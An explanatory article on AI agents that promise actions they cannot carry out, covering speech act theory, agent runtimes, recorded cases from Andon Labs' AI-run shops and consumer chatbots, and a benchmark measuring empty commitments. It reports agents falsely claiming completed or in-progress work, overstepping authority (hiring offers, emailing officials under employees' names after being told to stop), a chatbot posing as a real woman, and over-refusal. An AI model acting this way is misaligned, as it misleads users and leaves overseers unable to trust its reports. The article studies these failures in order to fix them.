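# When AI agents make commitments they cannot physically or legally keep

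## What makes a commitment impossible for an AI agent to keep

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model, a program that produces text, also takes actions such as searching documents, changing a booking or sending a message. Companies use agents to answer customers, and individuals use them as assistants. In this work, agents make commitments, which are statements by which an agent takes on an obligation to someone to do something, now or later. A typical one is "I'll remind you at 9 am." The model can produce that sentence whether or not anything will happen at 9 am. Often nothing can happen, usually because of how somebody set the agent up.

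### How an agent runs

A language model does nothing between calls. Software sends it text, the model produces a reply, and the computation stops. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its main programming interface as "stateless", meaning that developers must resend the whole conversation with each new message. A newer option, still in beta, stores the conversation on Anthropic's side, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request. The continuity a user sees therefore comes from the software around the model, called the runtime, which determines when the model runs, what information carries over between calls and which tools the model can call.

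The deployer, the person or company that puts the agent to work, writes the system prompt and chooses the tools. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. A tool is a software function with a name and a description, such as one that looks up a customer's account. To use a tool, the model produces a structured request, and the runtime executes the function and returns the result. The model can then call another tool or write its reply. A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a message and handing control back. Memory across conversations can also work through tools, with one that writes notes to storage and another that reads them later. If the deployer supplies no memory, each conversation starts with no record of earlier ones.

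After its turn ends, an ordinary chat agent does not run again until the user writes. An agent with a scheduler can run sooner, because the scheduler is a program that waits for a set time or event and then calls the model. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a scheduler in January 2025 with Tasks, a feature for paying subscribers that performs actions at set times and notifies the user by email or phone (Fortune, 2025). So of two assistants that use the same model, one may be able to send reminders while the other cannot. The model may have little information about which assistant it is running in. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Empty Commitments* that deployers describe the model's tools to it but almost never tell it whether it will run again.

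### What a promise requires

Philosophers had worked out what a promise presupposes long before any of this. The standard analysis belongs to speech act theory, which treats utterances as actions that can succeed or fail. Searle (1965), in *What is a Speech Act?*, listed nine conditions for a sincere promise. Some hold for serious speech in general, such as that both parties know the language and nobody is joking. Those peculiar to promising are that:

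- the speaker talks about a future act of his own;
- the hearer would prefer that he do it, and the speaker believes so;
- it is not already obvious that he will do it anyway;
- he intends to do it;
- he intends his words to put him under an obligation to do it.

Searle's list does not include ability as a separate condition, because he reasoned that anyone who intends an act must think it possible. This only constrains what the speaker believes, so a speaker who is wrong about his own powers can still meet the requirement.

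Twenty years later, Searle and Vanderveken (1985), in *Introduction to the theory of speech acts*, treated ability as a "preparatory condition", something that must be true in the world for the promise not to be defective. The promiser presupposes that he can do the act, and nobody can consistently promise something while denying that he is able to do it. This later version is more useful for AI agents. Whether a language model has intentions or beliefs is disputed, and an agent with no information about its runtime could satisfy the 1965 condition through ignorance, but if it cannot do what it promised, its promise is still defective under the 1985 condition.

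Searle and Vanderveken distinguish a speech act that is defective from one that fails outright. A promise of something the hearer does not want is defective, but it is still a promise. A layman who says "I hereby excommunicate you" has excommunicated nobody, because he lacks the institutional power. An agent's promise of a reminder it cannot send seems closer to the defective promise, since it gives the user an assurance they may well rely on. A job offer from an agent with no power to hire seems closer to the layman's excommunication.

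Computer scientists borrowed these ideas in the 1990s for multi-agent systems, in which programs from different makers have to deal with one another. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, defined a commitment as a relation between a debtor, a creditor, the group whose norms apply to them, and a condition that the debtor is to bring about. The version that Tang and colleagues use for language-model agents has six parts:

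c = ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩

Here the debtor x owes the creditor y (the promisee) the action α once the condition φ holds, within the time window δ, unless ρ releases the debtor. Suppose a user asks an agent for a 9 am reminder to pay the rent, and the agent agrees. The agent is x, the user is y, and α is sending the reminder. The condition φ is that 9 am arrives, δ is a short period around it, and ρ applies if the user says not to bother.

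A commitment here is something owed to another party. In *Commitments for MAS*, Singh contrasts it with the psychological kind, an agent's own resolve to stick to a plan, which was the standard notion in AI. *Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language* (Fornara and Colombetti, 2002) argues that when competing vendors build the agents, nobody can make strong assumptions about how another agent reasons internally, so the meaning of a message has to rest on something others can observe. For the same reason, Singh requires that commitments be judged by the state of the world and not by any agent's mental state. In his example, a commitment to make the sky green and a commitment to make it appear green to the creditor are satisfied by different things. He adds that a debtor can create a commitment just by saying the right words but usually cannot discharge one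 that way.

Language models can easily word a commitment that they lack the control to keep. *Extend Commitment Protocols with Temporal Regulations* (2011), a paper on commitments between software agents, calls a commitment "safe" if the debtor, the agent that owes it, has enough control to guarantee that it can be discharged. That control can come from the debtor's own actions or from commitments that others owe to it.

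### The kinds of impossibility

An AI agent cannot keep a commitment that requires a tool or a body it doesn't have. For example, an agent without an email tool cannot keep the promise "I'll email you the summary." Tang and colleagues call this a capability failure, and they include promises to remember something for next time when the agent has no memory store. Similarly, a café's ordering agent cannot carry a coffee to the table, though a tool that alerts a waiter might let it get the coffee delivered.

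An agent can't keep some commitments because it won't be running when they come due. An agent that says "I'll tell you when your package arrives" may be able to look up the package during the conversation but have nothing to start it again when the package arrives.

**Someone else's act.** A support agent says that a colleague will call back today. According to Searle and Vanderveken, one cannot promise that another person will do something, but one can promise to see to it that they do. Fornara and Colombetti include a similar rule in their language for software agents. Unless two agents have a relationship of authority, neither can directly commit the other. It can only make a request, which becomes a commitment when the other accepts. The support agent therefore cannot keep its promise unless it has a way to pass the request to a human. Tang and colleagues call this failure agentive.

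A single promise can be impossible to keep for several of these reasons. An agent with no tools that says "I'll email you the summary tomorrow" can neither send email nor act the next day. Comparing the promise with the agent's tools and schedule reveals all failures of this kind, but not the remaining kinds.

**No authority.** Authority is the power, given by a deployer or by law, to bind someone else by one's words or acts. If a shop allows refunds for 30 days and its agent promises one on day 60, the agent may have a refund tool that would pay out, but the shop never gave it the power to make that promise. The same is true of an agent that sends a flawless job offer for an employer who never authorized it to hire. A court might still hold the employer to the offer, in which case the employer, not the applicant, bears the loss.

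A commitment can be impossible to keep because the law forbids the promised action. For example, an online pharmacy's agent could promise to ship a prescription-only drug to a customer who has no prescription. Nobody can lawfully keep that promise, even if the ordering tool works, a courier is available, and the deployer has approved such sales.

**Some commitments require a legal person.** An agent that tells a tenant "I'll be the guarantor on your lease" can't keep that promise, whatever tools it has. A guarantor has to be able to owe money and be sued for it, and legal systems currently don't treat software as a person who can do either. The deployer could guarantee the lease instead.

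The remedy depends on why the agent can't keep the commitment. A deployer can add an email tool or a scheduler in an afternoon, and can decide to give an agent more authority. Keeping the pharmacy's promise or the guarantor's would require a change in the law.

### One reminder in five deployments

Whether an agent can keep a promise to send a reminder depends on its setup. Suppose a user writes, "Remind me to pay the rent at 9 am tomorrow", and the agent answers, "I'll remind you at 9 am." The five deployments below come from Tang and colleagues' benchmark. Each of the last three adds one ability to the basic tools, and none of them has email, text messages or a phone.

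| Deployment | What the agent has | Status of "I'll remind you at 9 am" |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | Text only | Empty |
| Basic tools | Clock, calculator, document search | Empty |
| Scheduler | Basic tools, plus reminders and timed tasks | Sound if the agent creates the reminder in that turn; otherwise unanchored |
| Memory | Basic tools, plus notes that last across conversations | Empty |
| Human ticket desk | Basic tools, plus tickets and escalation to a support team | Empty as worded; a promise that the team will send the reminder can be sound |

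An empty commitment is a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or runtime can carry out. If the agent has no tools, its promise to act later is clearly empty. Basic tools do not change this, because a clock lets a running agent check the time but cannot start the agent at the promised hour.

If the agent has a scheduler, the same words can be true. Tang and colleagues call the promise "anchored" if the agent calls the reminder tool before its turn ends. If the agent could have called the tool but didn't, the promise is unanchored. At 9 am the user cannot tell an unanchored promise from an empty one, because no reminder comes in either case. An agent with a scheduler can also make the opposite mistake, over-refusal, by saying "I can't set reminders" when it can.

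An anchored promise is not necessarily sound. Tang and colleagues' test checks only for a call to the right kind of tool and does not compare the details, so a reminder set for 9 pm would pass for a promise of 9 am. Schedulers also have limits that a promise can overlook. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, free users get loose windows such as "morning" and can have only three active tasks, while exact delivery times require an eligible paid plan. "I'll remind you in the morning" may therefore be a sound promise to a free user when "at 9 am" is not, and a fourth reminder has to wait until the user pauses or deletes an active task.

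A deployment that gives the agent memory is the most likely to mislead. The agent can save a note that the rent is due at nine, but it cannot message the user first, so it will find the note only if the user happens to write, which may not be until noon. Once it has saved the note, the agent can reasonably promise, "Next time we talk, I'll bring up the rent."

An agent that will not be running at 9 am cannot keep a promise to send a reminder itself at that time. If it has access to a ticket desk, it can file a ticket asking the support team to send the reminder at 9 am, and tell the user that it has done so. Tang and colleagues therefore class the request as partly doable. The agent's control is borrowed, because it depends on the team's commitment to act on tickets. If the team clears its queue at noon, the reminder will not go out on time.

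### False claims and broken promises

Sometimes the agent doesn't promise to act but claims it already has, as in "Done! Reminder set for 9 am." If no tool call in that turn set the reminder, this is a false action claim. It is a false statement about the past, whereas the other cases are promises about the future that the agent can't keep. It can occur in any of the five deployments, including the one with a working scheduler, and it leaves the user with the same mistaken belief that something has been arranged.

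A broken promise differs from an empty commitment in that the agent could have kept it, but something went wrong later. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* describes a life cycle in which a commitment whose condition has come true can end as satisfied or violated. An empty commitment could never be satisfied. Tang and colleagues point out that one reply and a description of the agent's setup are therefore enough to find an empty commitment, whereas finding a broken one takes a record of what the agent did afterwards.

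Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, placed agents in a simulated company chat where each had promised a colleague to do something once a condition held, such as booking a room when the agenda was final. The researchers wrote the promise themselves so that every model started from identical words, and the agent had the necessary tool throughout and took a turn after every step. In the runs where nobody cancelled and the system prompt gave no rules about cancelling, Llama-3.1-8B failed to carry out the promise in 64% of cases, gpt-6-luna in 36% and Qwen3.8-27B in 31%. The other three models failed in 8% to 17%. Some of these failures came from one badly specified task, which asked the agent to post an announcement but left out the text, and some models asked for the text instead of posting. The rest were broken promises that can't be explained by a missing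 tool or an agent that wasn't running.

Promises can also fail without any action by the agent. A scheduled task that was sound when the agent promised it may later stall because it is waiting for an approval or because an app account has lost its connection, and OpenAI tells users to check for both. An unanchored promise is an intermediate case, because the agent could have arranged to keep it when it made the promise but didn't. If the user writes again at eight the next morning, the agent can still make the missing call.

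## Recorded cases of promises that agents could not keep

Most of the well-documented cases come from experiments in which companies had AI agents run small businesses. Andon Labs, a startup that tests how agents behave when running a business, set up these experiments, and Anthropic hosted the first in its San Francisco office. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Agents make the business decisions, and people restock the machines for a fee. The other cases come from journalists and from customers who complained in public.

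These accounts record what an agent promised and often what happened next, but they are poor evidence of how common such promises are. The press rarely reports promises that agents kept, and outlets repeat each other's stories. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), for example, is a software-written entry in a database of AI incidents. It is based on coverage of one shop, and two of the three articles it lists have the same headline. Measuring how common these promises are takes controlled tests, such as Tang and colleagues' benchmark.

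### Promises that needed a body

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase of the office shop, which lasted about a month in 2025. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices, talk to customers on Slack, and email Andon Labs to ask for physical help. According to its system prompt, it was a digital agent, and people at Andon Labs could do jobs such as restocking for an hourly fee. The customers were Anthropic employees, who started trying to make it misbehave as soon as they could talk to it.

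On 31 March 2025, the AI agent Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah at Andon Labs, a person who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight, it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the cartoon *The Simpsons*. The next morning, it told customers that it would deliver their goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

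Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius responded by trying to send a string of emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then recorded a fictitious meeting with security at which it learned that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. It gave staff this explanation and went back to running the shop.

Anthropic does not know what set the episode off. Parts of the setup were misleading, since Claudius was told it was using email when its messages went through Slack. But a lack of information about its body can't explain the promise, because the system prompt covered that. The prompt also let Claudius pay Andon Labs to carry a snack to somebody's desk, so the part of the promise it could not keep was delivering "in person". Nobody seems to have been misled for long, as these customers knew better than almost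 anyone what kind of system Claudius was.

Reuters reported in August 2025 that Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired man in New Jersey who was cognitively impaired after a stroke, had been chatting on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot character created by Meta. The chatbot assured him that it was a real woman, invited him to visit and gave him an address in New York. The invitation implied that she would be there to meet him, which was impossible for a chatbot. He set out in March 2025 to catch a train, fell on the way, and died of his injuries a few days later. Unlike Claudius's customers, Wongbandue acted on what the chatbot told him, and no researchers were monitoring the exchange. His is one of the few serious cases involving an ordinary consumer product.

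A milder case occurred a year after the Claudius blazer incident. On 10 April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco gift shop managed by an agent called Luna. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced Luna's written messages. According to NBC News' *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?*, Luna emailed an art vendor about bulk discounts and said it would be happy to "come by the studio" to discuss them. This was probably a stock courtesy of business email, which a model can reproduce without an elaborate story about being human like Claudius's. The vendor could not easily have told the two apart. Luna could have offered to send one of its human employees.

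### Work that was supposed to continue after the reply

TechRadar's *I can't actually keep working on a long, manual task like this* describes an editor's wait for a spreadsheet. He asked ChatGPT to convert nine photographs of printed tables, with about 250 entries on the first registered British black belts in Brazilian jiu-jitsu. ChatGPT recommended transcribing the tables itself, in stages, and said its next message would contain a download link. When nothing had arrived an hour later, the editor asked how much longer it would take, and ChatGPT said two to three hours.

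The next day there was still no spreadsheet. When he asked again, ChatGPT said that it could not keep working in the background after a turn ended, but also that his question about timing had paused the work. This was also false, because there was no work to pause. After several more failed attempts, it admitted that it could never have done hours of transcription across turns, and that describing the first stage as "in progress" had implied that it could.

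ChatGPT could not keep its original promise, and its later progress report misstated what it was doing at the time. The false report did more damage, because a user who asks for an update is deciding whether to keep waiting. ChatGPT could still do much of the job. It eventually transcribed one page at a time, and the editor put the resulting files into a spreadsheet himself. A sound offer would have been "Send me the first page and I'll do it now."

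Users had described the same pattern on OpenAI's own forum. In *ChatGPT promises to come back but never does*, Andrew complained that GPT-4o kept saying it would return with finished code. One person replied that asking "How's it going?" usually got the task moving, but another tried this for two days and received only more promises. Both results make sense, since each message gave the model another chance to do the job or promise it again. A third user, who relied on ChatGPT to compensate for memory problems, reported more than a thousand such broken promises and sometimes noticed only weeks later that the work had never arrived. Nobody can check that number, and people with no complaint had little reason to post, but someone who uses an assistant to remember things is badly placed to notice what it fails to deliver.

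The shop agents' runtimes, by contrast, did restart them, and the agents could keep notes, but they tended to lose track of their commitments. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. In an earlier vending machine simulation by Andon Labs, an agent told customers it would issue refunds and never did, according to Daily Sabah.

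The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy, then lost track of it while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had issued warnings and arranged training, but it took no contractual action until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy. It then recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed and carried out the decision. At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona kept forgetting what it had already bought. Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026) quotes Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs, who blamed the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once. Once old orders fell outside it, Mona could no longer see them.

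Written notes help only if they are accurate. In 2026, about 25 journalists at Fortune tested another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, by asking it to buy supplies for a conference. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Vendo lost several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't while handling dozens of simultaneous requests. It then ordered everything the night before the event, and the goods arrived just in time. The journalists were deliberately trying to break the agent, but a heavy load was enough to produce the false notes without any trick. Vendo withstood other attempts, including a forged letter on hotel stationery.

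### Promises that other people had to keep

An agent that manages a shop often makes commitments on behalf of its staff, such as setting the opening hours. Luna did this before its shop had opened. It arranged for AT&T, the telephone company, to deliver a router at 8 am on a Sunday, and only afterwards asked Leah Stamm, an Andon Labs employee, whether she could be there to set it up. NBC News presents this as an example of Luna's autonomy, but it is also an example of an agent making an appointment that only someone else could keep.

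Accounts of the shop's first weekend differ slightly. SFist (2026) reported that Luna forgot to schedule a worker for opening day, then contacted its new employees and found one who could come in at the last minute. The Next Web reported that Luna lost the staff rota the day after opening and emailed every employee to ask if someone could work. NBC News says that the shop opened on a Friday, which makes the later date more likely if the problem happened at the weekend. In both accounts, the shop was able to open as promised because an employee agreed to give up part of a day.

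In June, two visitors from the psychiatry department of a Boston hospital tried to buy mugs at Andon Market, where customers place orders by talking to Luna on a telephone. Luna was offline, and the employee on duty could not accept any payment because nobody had authorized staff to do so. The purchase then took about two weeks of emails, with failed payment links and contradictory instructions, and the mugs arrived broken. This was a failure of the setup more than of any promise Luna made, because only Luna had the authority to sell and Luna could be offline.

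Mona's staff in Stockholm had similar trouble. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, which summarises a post by Andon Labs from 4 May 2026, reports that Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times in two weeks. Mona ordered expensive emergency deliveries to make up the shortfall. One came at 5 am and brought a barista in on his day off. On some days Mona ordered bread too late, and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

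Mona also sold promises that the café could keep. One customer paid $952 for 300 codes, each good for a free coffee, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry carry its name for three months. To keep these promises, the café needed baristas and had to stay open, which was not certain. It outlasted the pastry deal, but according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, by November it had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days the cost of running the model equalled or exceeded the café's revenue.

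### Promises made without authority

In the second phase of the office shop, Claudius ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It also had better tools and a manager, another agent called Seymour Cash with the title of CEO. In Anthropic's December follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), an employee reported seeing people take items from the fridge without paying. Claudius asked which items were missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although nobody knew who they were. It then asked the employee to become the shop's security officer and began negotiating a wage, offering $10 an hour.

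A second employee told Claudius that it had no authorization to hire anyone and that $10 was well below California's minimum wage. Claudius backed down and said the offer would have needed the CEO's approval anyway. Nothing suggests that Anthropic had authorized the CEO, another agent named Seymour Cash, to hire people either. The wage would have been unlawful even if Claudius had been allowed to hire.

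Something similar happened during a vote on the CEO's name. One employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague, Mihir. After someone proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir was the actual CEO, and the project's organisers had to take the position back for Seymour. Claudius had no power to appoint a CEO, just as the layman in Searle and Vanderveken's example has no power to excommunicate anyone.

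Luna's job offers resembled the one Claudius made, but people could rely on them. Luna advertised on the jobs site Indeed, interviewed around 20 people by video call with its camera off, and offered some of them work after one conversation of five to 15 minutes. Two accepted. Andon Labs is their legal employer, pays their wages and says it will intervene when necessary. The baristas in Stockholm also have contracts with Andon Labs. The company had in effect decided in advance to honor the offers, so the workers' jobs did not depend on whether software can employ anyone. The Next Web points out that liability will be harder to settle when an agent acts with nobody backing it.

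A home warranty company was less willing to honor its chatbot's promise. KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise* describes the case of Robert Brown, a customer in Utah whose air conditioner had failed. A technician got it working again but warned that it would not last. Brown contacted Choice Home Warranty through its online chat, which he thought was staffed by a person. He turned down an offer that would have cost him $1,800 and asked instead for the maximum payout of $3,000 to buy and install a unit himself. The chatbot agreed in writing and later told him several times that the payout "has been initiated".

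No money came. When Brown phoned, a representative told him that the company had been using the AI for about a week and that it was miscommunicating with people. The company refused to pay until KSL, a television station, contacted it. Brown then received his cheque. Since the company never commented, we don't know what limits it had put on the chatbot's authority, or whether a person would have made the same offer. Brown read his contract as allowing a cash payout. The company evidently could pay $3,000, so the promise could be kept, though not by the chatbot alone. The repeated assurances that payment was under way are harder to excuse because they appear to have been false.

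Katie Hass, who directs Utah's consumer protection agency, told KSL that a company is ultimately responsible for what its representatives say and that a robot can usually be one of them. A Canadian tribunal had reached a similar conclusion in Moffatt v Air Canada. Hass was describing the law in general, and her agency did not investigate Brown's case. His case is also not much like the well-known one in which a car dealer's chatbot agreed to a price of one dollar. Brown had a real claim and made a plausible counteroffer, and no one was playing a trick.

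Mona exceeded its authority by emailing Stockholm's alcohol licensing officials in the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that a human name would get a faster response. After being told to stop, it did the same under another colleague's name. An official who received any promise in these emails would have thought the named employee had made it, though that employee might not have known about it.

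### Promises that ran into the law

Another Anthropic employee asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260 in total, with the employee buying the onions directly in January. The shop would pay the employee the difference if the market price was higher, and the employee would pay the shop if it was lower. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law. Seymour then cancelled the plan and apologised for the "initial overreach".

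Anthropic says that the Act bans contracts of this kind, but the statute's wording is narrower. It prohibits onion futures made on a board of trade or under its rules, which may not cover an arrangement between an office shop and one customer. Either way, the agents made a mistake, because they were about to commit the shop to a bet on onion prices without checking whether the law allowed it. The employee who raised the idea may well have known it was a trap. Anthropic encouraged such testing and later invited Wall Street Journal reporters to attack the system too. The case is therefore good evidence that someone could lead these agents into a doubtful contract, but weak evidence that ordinary customers would.

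Luna overstated its legal position without anyone tricking it into doing so. In an email to NBC News, Luna said that it handled the full business, including "signing the lease", but a human had signed the three-year lease. Stamm explained that some of these documents legally require a handwritten signature and a notary. The website for the shop, Andon Market, called it the city's first "AI-owned" store and had Luna introduce itself as the owner, although the law does not allow software to own a shop. A landlord or customer with a claim against the shop would need to bring it against Andon Labs.

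Electronic identification was the obstacle in Sweden, where people commonly prove who they are online with BankID. Banks issue BankID to individuals, and an AI agent cannot hold one in its own right. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' report that Mona applied for an outdoor seating permit through a police website that did not require BankID. Mona included a generated sketch of the area, though it had never seen the street. The police sent the application back for revision, and Mona eventually got the permit.

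The sketch was a false statement rather than a promise, but an authority that issues permits relies on an applicant's drawing much as it would rely on a promise. If the website had required BankID, a human would have had to submit the form and might have looked at the sketch first. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objects that the police and the café's suppliers never agreed to take part in the experiment. He wants human operators involved in any outgoing action that affects other people. His objection also applies to Luna's art vendor, though an occasional invented courtesy takes up much less of a stranger's time than a bad permit application.

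### What made the shop's quotes more realistic

In the first phase of the office shop, Claudius often answered a request for a new product with a low price and an optimistic delivery time, without looking up either. It lost money on metal cubes this way. For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs instructed it to check both with its research tools before replying. They also gave it a web browser and an inventory system that always showed what it had paid for each item. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, which were more realistic. Anthropic considers the required check one of its most effective changes and compares it to the procedures a bureaucracy uses to avoid repeating mistakes.

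It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the check, because the models, tools and instructions all changed during the same period and customers had grown tired of pressing Claudius for bargains. Anthropic also gives no figures for how many delivery dates Claudius met before and after the check.

The agent CEO, Seymour Cash, was another attempt to restrain Claudius's promises. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic thinks the CEO may have hurt the business, and notes that it ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. Seymour was therefore likely to find an optimistic quote as reasonable as Claudius did, while checking a supplier's website could show that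 the quote was wrong.

A check like this protects only the parts of a promise it covers. Seymour had researched two onion suppliers before proposing its contract, and the $0.65 was a sensible mid-range estimate based on the prices it found.

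## The case for telling agents what they can do and checking their replies

Claudius's quotes became more realistic after Anthropic and Andon Labs required it to look up prices and delivery times before answering. Tang and colleagues, most of them computer scientists at Kean University in New Jersey, argue most fully that empty promises in general need this kind of remedy. They describe an empty commitment as a mismatch between the runtime and the model's assumptions about it. The deployer knows whether the agent will run again after its turn, but the model usually has to infer this from the tools it lacks. On this view, the fault lies in the deployment, and the deployer can fix it most easily.

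The view is attractive in practice because an empty commitment is visible in a single reply. A company can test for such promises before launch and can also catch one before the customer reads it.

### A test with 293 requests

Every request in the benchmark is for something that has to happen after the reply. There are 93 requests for reminders and 50 each for monitoring something, arranging a call back, delivering a piece of work later, and remembering a fact for the next conversation ("Remember that I'm allergic to shellfish for next time"). Each request follows a sentence or two of context, such as the user saying they are going through their bills.

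The researchers took 114 requests from a collection of commands to voice assistants and 26 from a collection of customer-support messages. They wrote the other 153, or 52% of the total, from templates. They also searched two large public logs of chatbot conversations, but none of those requests passed the researchers' review, because people mostly asked those chatbots to produce text rather than act later.

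They then put the requests to four small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 14B. The number before each "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training. Each model ran in the five deployments already described, with no tools, basic tools, a scheduler, memory or a ticket desk. It acted as a generic "helpful assistant" in half of the runs and as a support agent for a fictional energy company in the other half. The researchers also varied whether the system prompt included a short paragraph of facts about the runtime. Each model replied once to each request in each of the 20 resulting conditions, for a total of 23,440 replies.

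Without the paragraph of facts, the model received only its role, the current time and the descriptions of any tools. Tang and colleagues say this is the realistic condition because companies set up agents this way.

### How the checker works

The researchers built a checker because 23,440 replies were too many to read by hand. It works in three steps, illustrated below with the reply "I'll remind you at 9 am."

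A language model first reads the user's message and the agent's whole turn, and picks out every promise of later action. For the reminder, this detector records the exact words, who is to act (the agent), what triggers the action (a time), and what the agent would have to do (run later and reach the user), along with a confidence score. Its input doesn't identify the deployment, so it treats the same sentence the same way whatever tools the agent had. Its instructions exclude general statements such as "I can help you set reminders", suggestions that the user set an alarm, and promises inside text that the agent drafts for the user, such as a cover letter. It does record offers and promises that depend on the user's next message ("once you send the file, I'll review it"), but these don't count as failures because the agent will run again when the user writes.

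Fixed rules then decide whether the agent could keep the promise. The agent needs a scheduling or reminder tool to act later, a tool that writes to memory to recall something in a later conversation, and a ticket or an escalation to get another person to act. The promise of a 9 am reminder is empty if the agent has no tools, but the agent can keep it with a scheduler. In that case, the rules check whether the agent called the right tool in the same turn. A language model decides whether the agent could keep a promise only when the promise requires something the rules don't cover or when the detector's confidence is below 0.5.

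In the third step, a model answers five yes-or-no questions about the reply: whether it reports a completed action that no tool call performed, declines the request, tells the user how to get the result themselves, finishes the task on the spot, or mainly asks a question. A short program combines these answers with the results of the rules and gives each reply one label. False action claims, empty commitments and unanchored promises count as failures. A statement that the agent can't do something counts as a success if it's true and as an over-refusal if it's false. The researchers always report over-refusals next to failures, since an agent that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

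One OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, acts as both detector and judge. To test its labels, two people labelled 300 replies without seeing the checker's output, including 100 replies that both of them labelled. They agreed with each other almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.94 (1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The checker gave the same label as the annotators 77% of the time, for a kappa of 0.70. It caught 92% of the replies that the annotators considered failures, but they considered only 69% of the replies it flagged to be failures. The most common disagreement was over replies that the checker labelled empty commitments and the annotators labelled honest refusals or clarifying questions.

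### How often the small models failed

With no tools and no information about the runtime, the generic assistants failed in 45.9% of replies. They promised something impossible in 37.2% and claimed to have done something they hadn't in 8.7%. They honestly declined in another 41.2%, so the same models could also turn requests down. Failure rates ranged from 35.5% for Qwen to 59.7% for Ministral.

Because the checker raises false alarms, Tang and colleagues also give a stricter figure of 31.5%. This counts flags that the annotators would have rejected as non-failures, which amounts to multiplying 45.9% by the checker's 69% precision. The figure is meant as a lower bound because it adds nothing back for failures that the checker missed. However, it assumes that false alarms are about as common among replies from agents without tools as in the labelled sample, which came from all five deployments.

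The mix of requests affects the headline rate more than this correction does. Averaged over both roles, the models without tools failed on 82% of requests to remember something and 19% of requests to monitor something. They failed on 52% of the template requests, 26% of the voice-assistant commands and 12% of the customer-support messages. The templates supply nearly all of the memory requests, so a benchmark with fewer memory requests would have a lower headline rate. On the voice-assistant commands alone, which resemble what people actually ask for, the strict figure is still 18%.

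Adding a tool mainly removed the failures that the tool could address. The failure rate was 32.8% with basic tools, 28.8% with memory, 23.7% with a ticket desk and 14.8% with a scheduler. With a scheduler, the models' promises almost never failed because the models would not be running at the time. The models still promised to send emails and remember preferences, which none of their tools could do, and about a third of their promises were empty. Without tools, the support agents failed less often than the generic assistants, at 30.6%. But 27.3% of the support agents' promises were that a colleague or team would act, compared with 1.3% for the generic assistants. A ticket desk may therefore be the most useful addition for a company's support agent.

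Llama's results are good evidence for blaming the deployment, because its readiness to say yes led to empty promises when it had no tools and working reminders when it had a scheduler. Without tools, it failed in about half of its replies, more than Gemma or Qwen. With a scheduler, it backed 77% of its replies with a scheduling call, while the other three models did so in fewer than half. It also refused only 0.5% of the requests it could have carried out, compared with 15% for Qwen, the most careful model without tools.

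### Why the chat logs show a much lower rate

The researchers also estimated how often such promises occurred in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. These assistants had no tools, so any promise to act later was empty. From a sample of 49,368 replies, the checker assessed the 6,569 with promise-like wording, such as "I'll" or "saved", and a random 1,994 of the rest. This gave an estimate of 2.7 empty commitments per 1,000 replies. People then examined 49 of the flagged commitments and confirmed only seven. Most of the others were lines in stories, emails or role-play that the user had asked for, or descriptions of what the assistant was about to do in the same reply. Allowing for these errors, the rate falls to about 0.39 per 1,000.

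The two results are compatible. The benchmark measures what a model does when someone asks it to act later, while the logs show how often a promise went wrong across all chatbot uses. In 2023, few people asked a chatbot for a reminder. Tang and colleagues expect such requests to become common as companies sell assistants that follow up and monitor things. This is plausible, but their count does not measure current usage. To find its own exposure, a company would have to multiply the share of its requests that are of this kind by its model's failure rate on them.

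### Three fixes and what they cost

The easiest fix is to tell the agent what it can and cannot do. For an agent without tools, the researchers added four sentences of fact, with no advice, to the system prompt. They began with "You run only when the user sends a message" and went on to explain that the model could not act between messages, remember past conversations or contact anyone. For the other deployments, the researchers changed only the sentences that the extra tool affected.

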